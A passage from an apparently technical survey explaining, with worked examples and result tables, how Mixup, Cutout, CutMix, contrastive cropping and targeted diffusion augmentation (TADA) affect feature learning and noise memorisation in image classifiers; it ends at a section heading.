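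The table fits the theory by Zou and colleagues, but it also fits another. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs. Test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs with Mixup, but not with standard training. The decline began sooner on smaller training sets.

They attribute the fall to wrong labels. A blend of two photographs may look like a third class, or it may resemble one of the two original classes more or less than its label indicates. In a simplified regression problem, they show that gradient descent first approaches the correct solution and later drifts towards one that fits the faulty labels. Stopping Mixup early enough avoids this drift, regardless of what caused the early gain.

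The result for the second half favours this explanation of the late harm. If Mixup had merely come too late to help the rare features, accuracy should have matched the 74.2% reached without it, but it was lower. The two explanations can both be true, since one concerns Mixup's benefit and the other its harm.

Mixup's benefit does not seem to come from the very first epochs. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) reports that switching Mixup off for the first few epochs worked better than using it throughout, across various networks and datasets. Zhang and colleagues also used unmixed data for the first five epochs of their speech experiments, because this sped up training. A short delay need not contradict Zou and colleagues, because a common feature can only help a rare one after the network has begun to respond to it, and in the example above memorisation takes almost a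 hundred times as long as learning the common features.

### Two equally common features

A network can miss a useful feature because the feature is rare. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the network can also miss a feature that is as common as the one it learns. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, using λ = ½ so that every mixture is an equal blend of two examples.

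Each class has two features, and every example contains both. Their strengths vary but always add up to the same total, so a cow with a prominent head has less prominent legs. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies an example correctly after the other feature has been blanked out. Under standard training, the gradient again fades once one feature is enough, and the network learns exactly one of the two for almost every class (Theorem 4.6). With midpoint Mixup, it learns both for every class (Theorem 4.7).

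To see why, suppose the scores are linear. Each image's two feature strengths add up to 1, and the score for each class is 10 times the strength of its first feature. Blend a cow whose first feature has strength 0.9 with a horse whose first feature has strength 0.1. Blending halves both strengths, so the scores are 4.5 for "cow" and 0.5 for "horse", and the network gives a 98% probability of a cow rather than a horse, while the label is 50%. If the score instead uses both features equally, every cow and every horse scores 5 in the blend, and the prediction is always 50%. Only a network that weights the two features equally can fit all such blends.

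This argument depends on mixing different classes, because a blend of two cows is labeled "cow" whichever feature the network uses. The argument therefore fits the poor results of mixing within classes better than the coupling theory does.

To test it, Chidambaram and colleagues attached a second image to every training image as extra colour channels. Each class was always paired with the same other class, so the attached image predicted the label just as well as the original did. They scaled the two images by random amounts that added up to 1. In the test set, the attached image was blank.

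| Test error of a ResNet-18 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 16.6% | 27.8% | 69.3% |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mixup with λ uniform | 9.7% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

The attached image is a spurious feature, and Mixup helped the networks learn the good feature beside it. But because the channels are blank, the test covers only the case where the spurious feature is missing. A network that has learned both features could still fail if the attached image came from the wrong class.

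### What the two models leave out

Each model leaves out a difficulty that the other includes. The model by Chidambaram and colleagues has no random noise to memorise, and one feature is enough for perfect accuracy on new data from the same source. They point out that learning both features helps only if the test data lacks a feature that the training data had. The model by Zou and colleagues includes noise and rare features, but each example contains only one feature at full strength.

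Both proofs assume extreme conditions. For 10,000 examples, Zou and colleagues need patches with far more than 10²⁴ coordinates. Their network is also narrow. Their main analysis fixes λ, though they add in the conference version that inputs and labels can use different values of λ. Chidambaram and colleagues need a dimension at least on the order of k²⁰ for k classes, and an activation that raises small responses to the eighth power.

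### When Mixup learns the wrong thing

Mixup can fail even on its own training set. The 2021 paper by Chidambaram and colleagues gives an example with three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, where the outer two belong to class A and the middle one to class B. Averaging the outer points gives the middle point, but with the label A. Of the three ordered pairs whose midpoint is 1, two (0 with 2, and 2 with 0) produce the label A and one (1 with itself) produces B, so a network trained on midpoints should give the middle point a two-thirds probability of being A.

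In their experiment, a small network's estimate of this probability was 16% with α = 1, 60% with α = 32 and 65% with α = 128. They prove that the problem disappears if no training point lies on a line between two others in this way. Photographs seem to meet this condition. Even with α = 1,024, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images was within a percentage point of its accuracy with standard training.

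Spurious features are a more serious problem. The pressure towards constant scores that makes midpoint Mixup learn both features can also make a model ignore one of them. If one feature looks identical in every example of a class while the other varies, the easiest way to keep the score constant is to use only the first. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves this for linear models with two classes and almost any symmetric distribution of λ. Under Mixup, as the steadier feature's variation within a class shrinks to zero, so does the weight on the more variable feature. Standard training with weight decay keeps at least half of the squared weight on the more variable feature, provided that feature separates the classes more widely.

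A cow's appearance varies with its pose, its distance and the light, so a uniform background could easily be the steadier feature. Chidambaram and Ge tested this on handwritten digits. They tinted the background very slightly in a colour that depended on the digit, then swapped the colours between digits in the test images. A small network trained with Mixup had a high test error at every value of α from 0 to 8, while standard training with weight decay gave a much lower error. Altering a single pixel value in photographs of planes and cars had the same effect on a linear classifier.

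These experiments show that Mixup does not eliminate reliance on a steady spurious feature. They are weaker evidence that Mixup increases this reliance, because standard training without mixing (α = 0) failed too. Chidambaram and Ge see no conflict with the result by Zou and colleagues, in whose data the common and rare features are both perfectly steady and only the noise varies.

### Rare spurious features

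None of these papers examines whether common features also help a network learn rare spurious ones under mixup. Zou and colleagues' update rule suggests they would. Suppose a few of the cow photographs have a farm's logo where the cow feature would be. Blending one of them with a brown cow gives a patch of 0.7v plus 0.3 times the logo, and the gradient step is the same as for the black cow. Mixup would therefore teach the network to respond to the logo, whereas a network trained the standard way would have ignored it and memorised those photographs.

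By the same reasoning, a logo that is equally common among cows and horses would do little harm. The "cow" filters would learn it from cow photographs and the "horse" filters from horse photographs, so the two effects would cancel in the prediction. Even a logo found only on cows would get a response of about ρ, which is too small to outweigh a common feature but could outweigh an equally rare good one, such as a black horse standing next to the logo.

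The common feature that helps the network learn a rare one may itself be spurious. If v is grass, blending a cow on grass with a cow in a desert still increases the network's response to the desert cow, which should help on pictures without grass. But in the example with 10,000 photographs, the response to the animal would remain about a thousandth of the response to the grass. A common spurious feature would still determine the prediction in pictures where it indicates the wrong class, so Mixup would do little for worst-group accuracy.

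## Cutout and CutMix: removing and exchanging parts of images

Cutout and CutMix remove part of an image completely, whereas Mixup keeps every part of both images visible but fainter. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image and keeps the label. CutMix fills the removed region with the same region of another training image and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to the area each image covers.

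### Blank squares and pasted rectangles

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, wanted to prepare networks for partly hidden objects. Deleting scattered pixels has little effect because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, but a blank square removes a whole region. Their early version blanked out the areas the network had responded to most strongly in the previous epoch, often a head, a leg or a wheel, to make the network use less prominent features. Randomly placed squares worked just as well, so DeVries and Taylor dropped the targeting.

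On CIFAR-10, cutting out a 16 by 16 pixel square reduced a ResNet18's error from 10.6% to 9.3% without other augmentation, and from 4.7% to 4.0% with flips and crops. Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell, eventually below the accuracy without Cutout. Letting some squares extend past the edge of the image also mattered, apparently because the network needs to train on some nearly whole images.

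Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that blank pixels waste training data. Their method combines images A and B as

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B and ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B,

where M is a mask of ones with a rectangle of zeros, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. They draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and give the rectangle a share 1 − λ of the area. With λ = 0.75, for example, the rectangle is half as wide and half as high as the image.

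| Test error | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.68% | 16.45% | 3.85% |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 16.53% | 3.10% |
| Mixup | 22.58% | 15.63% | 3.09% |
| CutMix | 21.40% | 14.47% | 2.88% |

Neither Cutout nor label smoothing, which makes the target label slightly less certain, helped on CIFAR-100 by itself. Together they reduced the error to 15.61%, so part of CutMix's advantage over Cutout may come from its softer labels.

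Yun and colleagues think both methods make a network use the less distinctive parts of an object, such as a person's leg, as well as distinctive parts like the head. When they gave an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 a photograph of a Saint Bernard with part blanked out, heat maps showed the network responding to the dog's belly.

### Three kinds of features and two kinds of noise

*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) analyses both methods in a version of the patch model. Each class has its own features, some common, some rare and some extremely rare. An image contains one feature, in one of its P patches. Another patch contains strong "dominant" noise, and the remaining P − 2 contain weaker background noise. The dominant noise patch also contains a common feature from a randomly chosen class, at a low strength α.

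The network has one filter per class and a smoothed leaky ReLU activation, which is close to a line of slope 1 for positive responses and a line of smaller slope for negative ones. Responses therefore grow at a fairly steady rate, which again depends on how many examples contain a feature and on the squared length of a noise patch. Oh and Yun assume this order, from fastest to slowest:

1. common features
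2. dominant noise
3. rare features
4. background noise
5. extremely rare features

Their three theorems give the accuracy on new images from the same distribution. The table shows the resulting accuracies when 80% of images have common features, 15% have rare ones and 5% have extremely rare ones.

| Training | Common | Rare | Extremely rare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Theorem 3.1) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
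| Cutout (Theorem 3.2) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 97.5% |
| CutMix (Theorem 3.3) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Networks trained with any of the three methods classify the original training images perfectly. Under standard training, the network again memorises the strongest noise before it learns the rare features. Unlike the theorem by Shen and colleagues, Theorem 3.1 also covers training after the network first fits its training set, for a number of steps up to a large polynomial in the dimension d. The network therefore still fails to learn the rare features when it trains much longer within that limit.

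The result also partly answers whether ReLU-like networks learn as little about rare features as the networks that Shen and colleagues studied. Suppose that 100 training images contain a rare feature and the dominant noise has a squared length of 10,000. When the response to the noise reaches 1, the response to the feature is about 0.01. The network has learned a little of the feature, but a common feature's trace of strength 0.2 contributes about 0.2 and outweighs it. As in the model by Zou and colleagues, the prediction is then no better than a random guess. Oh and Yun include the traces to prove this error rate. Without them, even a response of 0.01 might be enough for a correct prediction, since new noise barely overlaps with memorised noise in high dimensions.

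### How often Cutout removes the right patch

Suppose each image has eight patches and Cutout blanks out two of them at random. The two patches cover a quarter of the image, as a 16-by-16 square does on CIFAR-10. There are 28 ways to choose them.

| What the mask removes | Masks | What the network can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the feature nor the dominant noise | 15 | Feature, dominant noise, background noise |
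| The dominant noise but not the feature | 6 | Feature, background noise |
| The feature but not the dominant noise | 6 | Dominant noise, background noise |
| Both | 1 | Background noise |

In 6 of the 28 copies (21%), the feature remains but the dominant noise is gone. A network that has memorised the dominant noise still cannot classify these copies, so they keep their weight of about one half in the gradient. The only noise left in them is background noise. The network learns a rare feature faster than it memorises background noise, so it learns the feature.

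For an extremely rare feature, the order is reversed. A mask that covers two patches cannot remove all six background patches, so the network memorises those that remain, and the gradient fades before the network learns the feature.

Cutout does not prevent memorisation. Seven of the 28 copies contain no feature but still have the label, so the network can fit them only by memorising their noise, and Theorem 3.2 shows that it does. Cutout helps because some copies make the network learn the rare feature early enough.

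A mask that removes C of P patches deletes the dominant noise and keeps the feature with probability

C(P − C) / (P(P − 1)).

With eight patches, the chance of removing the noise but keeping the feature is 12.5% when one patch is removed, 21% for two, 27% for three and 29% for four. The chance of losing the feature rises faster, from 12.5% to 50%. Oh and Yun think the same trade-off explains DeVries and Taylor's finding that accuracy first rises and then falls as the square gets larger. They suggest that a method that could locate and remove the noise would work better than random masks.

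### Why CutMix makes every patch count equally

With CutMix, Oh and Yun could not follow the responses step by step, because they rise and fall during training. They instead work out where training ends. Let z be the amount that one patch adds to the network's output:

z = φ(w₁ · x) − φ(w₋₁ · x),

where φ is the activation and w₁ and w₋₁ are the two filters. The output is the sum of z over all patches. As a function of the filters, the CutMix loss has a complicated shape. As a function of the contributions z, it is convex, like a bowl, because the logistic loss is convex and the output is just a sum.

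Standard training constrains only the total contribution of the patches in each photograph, and many combinations of patch contributions give the same total. CutMix also constrains the totals for mixtures of patches from different photographs. Oh and Yun show that there are enough mixtures to isolate the contribution of each patch, which makes the loss strictly convex, with only one minimum.

At that minimum, every patch from a class contributes the same amount, whether it holds a common feature, an extremely rare one or noise, because the label depends only on how many patches come from each class. For eight patches and two equally large classes, the equation for the minimum gives a contribution of about 0.46 per patch. An intact cow photograph then has an output of 3.7, or a predicted probability of 98% that it shows a cow.

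A mixture of six patches from a cow photograph and two from a horse photograph has a label of 75% cow. The network with equal contributions has an output of (6 − 2) × 0.46 and predicts 87% cow. A network that puts the whole 3.7 on the patch with the feature predicts 98% if the mixture includes the cow's feature but not the horse's, 50% if it includes neither, and 2% if it includes only the horse's. Spreading the response over all the patches therefore fits the labels much better.

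Oh and Yun show that gradient descent cannot get stuck away from the minimum, even though it adjusts the filters and not the contributions. The patches are nearly at right angles to one another and the leaky ReLU's slope is never zero, so a change in the filters can alter each contribution almost independently. Wherever the loss is nearly flat in the filters, it is therefore also nearly flat in the contributions, which happens only near the minimum.

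CutMix therefore works differently from the augmentations in the patch models of earlier sections. The network may learn the common features first, but its final responses do not depend on the order in which it learns them. Oh and Yun contrast this with Mixup's gradient coupling, which acts early in training. CutMix's benefit for extremely rare features comes late, so stopping it halfway through training, as Zou and colleagues did with Mixup, could lose this benefit.

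### Memorised noise and patches of grass

A network trained with CutMix memorises noise thoroughly because every patch contributes equally to its output. In the example, seven of the eight patches contain noise and account for seven eighths of the output on a training photograph. A new photograph contains different noise, so only the feature still contributes. The output falls from 3.7 to 0.46, and the probability of the correct class falls from 98% to 61%. Accuracy in the model is still perfect, but the margin is small, and Oh and Yun warn that the memorised noise could reduce accuracy on real images.

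They do not consider spurious features, but their argument extends to them. Suppose that every cow photograph has a patch of grass and no horse photograph does. The grass then acts as one more patch from the class "cow" and contributes +0.46, as much as the cow itself. A cow on sand has an output of +0.46, and the network classifies it correctly. A horse on grass has an output of −0.46 + 0.46 = 0, which favors neither class. If the grass fills three patches, the output is +0.93 and the network classifies the horse as a cow.

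On this reasoning, CutMix ensures that the network learns the animal, however rare its appearance, but the background also gains influence in proportion to its area. If a few horses in the training set also stood on grass, the grass's contribution should be smaller but still positive. The experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues with an attached second image comes closest to testing this, but it used Mixup and tested only the equivalent of the cow on sand.

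Dividing labels by area can also do harm without any shift in the data, because a pasted rectangle counts towards the class of the image it came from even if it contains only background. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) compared accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with and without mixing. CutMix lowered accuracy in 225 classes and Mixup in 332. Leaving a small share of the training data unmixed reduced the number of classes that lost accuracy and raised average accuracy by just under 0.2 percentage points with either method.

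### Simulations and CIFAR-10

Oh and Yun first tested their theory on 300 artificial examples, each with three patches of 2,000 numbers. Standard training learned only the common features, Cutout also learned the rare ones, and CutMix learned all three kinds almost equally. With CutMix, the response to the common feature rose and then fell, which their analysis allows. Networks with ten filters per class gave the same results, whether the smoothed ReLU activation was leaky or ordinary.

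The simulation did not satisfy the assumptions of the theorems. Each class had about 23 examples with its rare feature, while the background noise had a squared length of about 45, so the network should have memorised the background noise first. Cutout still helped, which suggests that the required order is stricter than necessary. This matters because the theorems need enormous dimensions. In Oh and Yun's example parameters, one required gap is a factor of d^0.005, which reaches 10 only when d = 10²⁰⁰. In seminar slides also titled *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Chulhee Yun calls the high dimension the main limitation of this kind of data model.

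On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with flips and crops was 95.16% accurate. Adding Cutout raised this to 96.05%, and adding CutMix instead raised it to 96.29%. Oh and Yun also pasted parts of cat pictures into dog pictures, made 500,000 such images for each mixing ratio, and compared the networks' scores for "dog" and "cat". The difference between the two scores had fewer extreme values in the network trained with CutMix. This fits the theory, since the scores of a network that responds equally to all patches should not depend on which ones the mask selects. However, we would expect the same result from any network trained on such mixtures.

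To see which images benefit, they trained on a tenth of the training set and tested on the rest. They ranked the misclassified images by C-score, a published measure of how regular an image is. Images that are hard to classify have low C-scores.

| C-score of misclassified images | Mean | Lower quartile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.687 | 0.615 | 0.782 |
| Cutout | 0.679 | 0.599 | 0.775 |
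| CutMix | 0.670 | 0.575 | 0.767 |

The images still misclassified are slightly harder, as expected if Cutout fails only on extremely rare features while standard training also fails on rare ones. But the differences are small, and almost any method that improves accuracy will correct the easier mistakes first. The images that only the augmented networks classified correctly are more suggestive, because they included frogs of unusual colours.

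### Removing features and mixing them

In Oh and Yun's model, each image has one feature, and a feature is hard to learn because few images contain it. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* instead uses Allen-Zhu and Li's model, in which most images contain two features of their class and a network that has learned one can ignore the other. In the paper's classification, Cutout, random crops and colour changes remove some of these features, Mixup mixes in features of other images, and CutMix does both.

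Removing parts of images teaches the network the feature it would otherwise neglect. If an aircraft's nose is hidden, the network can recognise the aircraft only by its tail. Suppose that 80% of images show both features, 10% show only the nose and 10% show only the tail. If the mask hides one feature at random in a quarter of the images that show both, the share showing only the tail rises from 10% to 20%. Theorem 4.3 shows that the network then learns both features of every class, whereas under standard training it learns only one.

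The proof assumes that if an image has only one feature, the augmentation always leaves at least a fixed fraction of that feature's strength. The accuracy losses that Balestriero and colleagues found in some ImageNet classes suggest that real masks and crops don't guarantee this.

Mixing has a different effect (Theorem 4.6). In this model, an image's own features have a strength of at least 1, while stray features of other classes have at most 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.6. Mixing weakens the image's own features by C₂ and strengthens the stray ones by C₃, so the margin shrinks to 0.6 − C₂ − C₃. To fit the training set anyway, the network has to respond more strongly to the features it uses, by a factor of at least

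0.6 / (0.6 − C₂ − C₃).

If C₂ and C₃ are both 0.2, the factor is 3. The stronger response helps on test images that are noisier than the training images. On ordinary test images, mixing alone gives no advantage over standard training, because the network still learns only one feature per class.

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that midpoint Mixup does learn both features. Theorem 4.6 doesn't contradict this result, because it requires the image's own features to remain stronger than the others, which rules out the equal blends used in midpoint Mixup.

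CutMix should have both benefits (Theorem 4.8), and so should random crops combined with Mixup. The experiments tested each method on two convolutional networks and two datasets.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 73.8% | 50.7% | 62.3% |
| Colour changes | 64.2% | 74.3% | 51.1% | 62.9% |
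| Cutout | 66.9% | 77.6% | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Random crops | 69.3% | 77.8% | 56.2% | 65.3% |
| Mixup | 67.4% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 64.9% |
| CutMix | 71.5% | 79.2% | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| Random crops and Mixup | 71.4% | 79.6% | 58.9% | 68.1% |

Crops and Mixup together did about as well as CutMix in every column. This supports the idea that removal and mixing have separate benefits. It also counts somewhat against Oh and Yun's explanation that CutMix does better because it exchanges individual patches, since crops and Mixup don't do that. However, we can't tell from test accuracy which features a network has learned, so similar scores could have different causes.

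SaliencyMix, a variant that makes sure the pasted rectangle contains part of the object, was only 0.1 to 0.2 points more accurate than CutMix. As with the early version of Cutout, choosing the region carefully gained little over choosing it at random.

### Matching two halves of an image without labels

In all these models, standard training learns at least the common features. Without labels, augmentation can decide whether a network learns any good features at all. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, study a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for other images. If x⁺ and x⁺⁺ are the two copies, the loss is

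−τ log( exp(sim(x⁺, x⁺⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x⁺, x′)/τ) ),

where sim is the inner product of the network's outputs, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over x⁺⁺ and many other images.

Each input in their model is a sparse signal plus dense noise. The signal consists of a few good features out of d possible ones, so each feature is rare. The noise affects every coordinate, has a much greater total length than the signal, and is different in every image.

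Without augmentation, the two copies are identical. The network can then most easily match an image with itself, and distinguish it from all others, by its noise, which is different in every image. Good features are less useful for this because other images share them. Wen and Li prove that the network's output for an image points in almost exactly the same direction as its output for the noise alone (Theorem 3.2). A linear classifier trained on these outputs fails, however many labelled examples it has. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled images, so this failure, unlike noise memorisation in the patch model, is not due to a small training set.

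The augmentation is a simplified version of random cropping that makes two copies of the input. It assigns each coordinate at random to one copy, sets it to zero in the other, and doubles the values that remain. The copies have no coordinates in common, and the noise in one gives no information about the noise in the other. A good feature is still present in both copies because it is spread over many coordinates. For example, suppose a feature has four coordinates of ½ each. A filter with the same pattern has a response of 1 to the whole feature. If one copy keeps any two of the coordinates and the other copy keeps the remaining two, the doubling makes the filter's response to each copy 1 as well.

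The network can therefore match the copies only through the good features. With this augmentation, it learns all of them, and each filter responds to just a few. The noise has almost no effect on the output (Theorem 3.4). A linear classifier then needs only slightly more than d labelled examples to reach nearly perfect accuracy.

The result depends on noise being independent across coordinates, but the overall colour of a photograph is not independent in this way, since any two crops have similar colours. When Wen and Li trained networks on CIFAR-10 with crops alone, the networks learned some meaningful features but also many mixtures of colours, and images of different classes did not form clear clusters. Adding random colour distortion removed many of the colour features and produced clearer edges, shapes and clusters. These are mainly visual comparisons, but they agree with the theory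 that a network learns whatever the two copies still have in common.

Colour distortion does this whether or not colour is useful. Networks trained on the same dataset with labels and without colour distortion learned many more colour features, presumably because colour helps to identify some classes. Grass causes the opposite problem, because two crops of a cow in a field usually both contain some grass. A network can therefore match the crops by the grass and never learn to recognise the cow.

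## Generated images for the examples a network learns last

Most of the augmentations described so far apply to every training image, including those the network would learn easily without them. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) augments only the images that a network is slow to learn. Its method, TADA (targeted diffusion augmentation), makes new versions of these images with a diffusion model, which generates a picture from noise step by step. Some earlier methods generated 10 to 30 times as many images as the original training set contained.

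### How TADA chooses and varies images

TADA has four steps:

1. Train the network on the original images for a few epochs.
2. Divide each class into two clusters of images with similar network outputs, and take the cluster with the higher average loss.
3. Partly cover each image in that cluster with noise, then have the diffusion model remove the noise, guided by a prompt such as "a photo of a dog".
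4. Add the results to the original training set and train a new network from the beginning.

The noisy version of an image x is √a x + √(1 − a) ε, where ε is random noise and a is between 0 and 1. With moderate noise, the object's shape and position remain, and the diffusion model has to generate new fine detail.

The slow cluster contains about 30% of the images in CIFAR-10, 40% in CIFAR-100, 60% in Tiny-ImageNet and 65% in ImageNet. In the slow CIFAR-10 images, the object is often small, partly outside the frame or hard to distinguish from the background.

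### Repeated noise and new noise

The theory uses a patch model with two good features, one easy to learn and one hard. Each image contains one of them. The easy feature has strength βₑ and appears in a share α of the images. The hard feature has a lower strength β_d and appears in the rest, so it can be both faint and infrequent. The network cubes each filter's response, so a response s to the hard feature grows in proportion to

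(1 − α) β_d³ s².

For the easy feature, the factor in front of s² is αβₑ³. If α is 0.7 and the hard feature is half as strong as the easy one, the response to the hard feature initially grows about 19 times more slowly. The difference in strength accounts for a factor of 8, and the difference in frequency for only 2.3.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the slow images. Let k be the number of versions of each slow image in the new training set, including the original. A set of N images then grows to N′ = αN + k(1 − α)N. Every version pushes the filters towards the hard feature, whether it is a repeat or a faithful variant. The effect on the noise is different. One image with noise ξ pushes a filter w towards that noise by

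(3/N′) ℓ (w · ξ)² ‖ξ‖²,

where ℓ is the image's weight in the gradient. Repeating the image k times multiplies this by k. A generated variant has new noise, so each noise vector gets the push from only one image.

Suppose that N = 1,000, α = 0.7 and k = 5.

| Training set | Images | Share with the hard feature | Share with the same noise as a given slow image | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
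| Original | 1,000 | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| Slow images repeated | 2,200 | 68% | 5 in 2,200 | 300 |
| Slow images with generated variants | 2,200 | 68% | 1 in 2,200 | 1,500 |

Repetition speeds up both the learning of the hard feature and the memorisation of the slow-to-learn images by a factor of 2.3, so it does not change which happens first. Generated variants also speed up learning by a factor of 2.3, but they slow memorisation by a factor of 2.2. If the cube of the noise length is 100, the network needs about 100 distinct images to learn a feature of strength 1 before memorising the images, and about 800 for a feature of strength ½. The 300 original images are too few for the weaker feature, even when repeated, but 1,500 distinct versions are enough.

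Theorem 4.2 allows for a generator that adds more noise than the original images contain. It compares the average push towards noise in the two enlarged sets. Generation does better as long as the noise in a generated image produces less than k + 1 times the push produced by the noise in an original image. With k = 5 and random initial weights, the generated noise vectors can be up to about 57% longer than the original noise vectors. The theorem covers single gradient steps early in training and does not bound the test error.

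Theorem 4.3 concerns SGD, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of images. Repetition increases the variance of this estimate because a batch can contain the same image twice. For batches of 128 from CIFAR-10 with k = 5, the theorem's formula gives an increase of only 0.3%. Nguyen and colleagues measured a visible difference in gradient variance between repetition and generation, but duplicates within a batch can explain very little of it.

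### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The idea of targeting images that the network learns late comes from a comparison with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, but requires two gradient calculations per step.

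Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) show in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* that SAM learns features at more even speeds. Its uphill step weakens the network's response to both features, but more so for the easy one. Suppose it lowers the easy response by 20% and the hard one by 2%. The gradient depends on the square of the response, so the hard feature's contribution relative to the easy one's rises by a factor of 0.98²/0.80², or 1.5. Ordinary gradient descent would produce the same ratio if the hard feature were 14% stronger.

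Their theorem about many consecutive steps is weaker evidence, and it covers only early training. It proves that after the same number of steps, the gap between the two responses is smaller under SAM than under gradient descent. But the proof also shows that SAM learns both features more slowly during this period, and a lower learning rate would shrink the gap too. The proof does not show that SAM learns the hard feature faster, as the TADA paper describes it. In a simulation, SAM's response to the hard feature did overtake gradient descent's, but only late in training.

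The 2024 method, USEFUL, imitates SAM by adding one repeat of each slow image. This reduced a ResNet18's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.07% to 4.79%, and repeating random images helped much less. The calculation above implies that repetition should not help, but USEFUL's theory assumes different data, where every image contains the hard feature and most also contain the easy one. If the images that lack the easy feature are repeated, the network learns that feature later, so the images that contain it keep contributing to the gradient for longer.

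Doubling the loss on the slow images raised the error to 5.33%. This result is harder to reconcile with either model, because doubling the loss should change the relative gradients in the same way as repeating the images. One difference is that each repeat gets its own random crop and flip, so the two copies are not quite identical.

USEFUL also only loosely reproduces SAM's solution. The largest curvature of the loss at the end of training was 53.8 with SGD, 41.8 with USEFUL and 12.4 with SAM.

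### Repetition, generation and full augmentation

For TADA, Nguyen and colleagues varied k while training a ResNet18 with SGD. Without extra images, the error on CIFAR-10 was again 5.07%.

| Test error with k versions of each slow image | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, repeats | 4.79% | 5.01% | 5.04% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-10, generated variants | 4.57% | 4.52% | 4.45% | 4.42% |
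| CIFAR-100, generated variants | 21.13% | 21.27% | 20.26% | 20.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, generated variants | 32.90% | 30.88% | 30.64% | 31.28% |

Repeating the examples more times cancelled most of the benefit of the first repeat, while adding more generated variants continued to help on CIFAR-10. This fits the theory's distinction between repeated and new noise.

Targeting the slow images also worked better than augmenting all of them. With k = 2, TADA had a lower error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than training with a generated version of every image, or with the same number of variants of random images. Targeting also helped without diffusion. Adding copies altered by TrivialAugment gave an error on CIFAR-10 of 4.26% when the copies were of the slow images and 4.48% when they were of all images. With both TrivialAugment and diffusion, the errors were 3.81% and 4.20%.

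The noise calculation does not explain this advantage. With k = 2 in the example above, there are 600 distinct images with the hard feature whether or not the easy images also get variants, so the network learns that feature and memorises its images in the same order in both cases. Full augmentation might do worse because it includes more flawed images, or because it does not slow the learning of the easy feature relative to the hard one.

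On ImageNet, they made the variants with Boomerang, a method that uses a diffusion model to generate images close to an existing one.

| Training on ImageNet | Images augmented | Accuracy, ResNet18 | Accuracy, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0% | 67.23% | 73.24% |
| Slow images repeated | 65% | 68.86% | 74.04% |
| Boomerang on all images | 100% | 68.95% | 73.72% |
| Boomerang on slow images | 65% | 69.28% | 74.77% |

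Repetition alone provided most of the gain for ResNet18 and about half for ResNet50. Some of that gain may be due to longer training, since the networks trained for only 16 epochs and the added images made each epoch 65% longer. Longer training cannot explain why targeted augmentation beat full augmentation, which had even longer epochs.

TADA also reduced the error on CIFAR-10 for VGG19, DenseNet121 and a small vision transformer. The largest gain was for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. TADA reduced its error from 37.3% to 27.4%, while repetition reduced it to 34.2%. An error of 37% on CIFAR-10 suggests that the network was poorly trained, so this gain may not hold with better training. For Swin-T, a transformer, TADA reduced the error from 16.1% to 14.6%, and repetition alone reduced it to 14.9%.

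In object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them, the slow images were those with at least one misclassified object, which made up about 75% of the MS-COCO dataset. Training with generated variants of every image raised a standard accuracy score from 44.3 to 45.8, and training with variants of only the slow images raised it to 46.3.

### The cost, and the comparison with SAM

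SGD with TADA beat SAM without TADA on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Adding TADA to SAM reduced the error on Tiny-ImageNet by a further 2.8 percentage points, so the generated images help even when training already uses SAM.

The savings are smaller than they first appear. *TADA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of conference slides, lists the method's data ratio as 0.3–0.6, against 10 and 30 for two earlier methods, but the 0.3–0.6 is the share of images that get variants. The main results use four variants per slow image on the CIFAR datasets and three on Tiny-ImageNet, which enlarges the training sets by 120% to 180%. An epoch of SGD on the enlarged CIFAR-100 set processes 2.6 times as many images as one on the original set, where SAM roughly doubles the computation per epoch. TADA also has to generate the images, although it saves time by taking several variants from different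 stages of the denoising process.

### Examples that are slow because they are wrong

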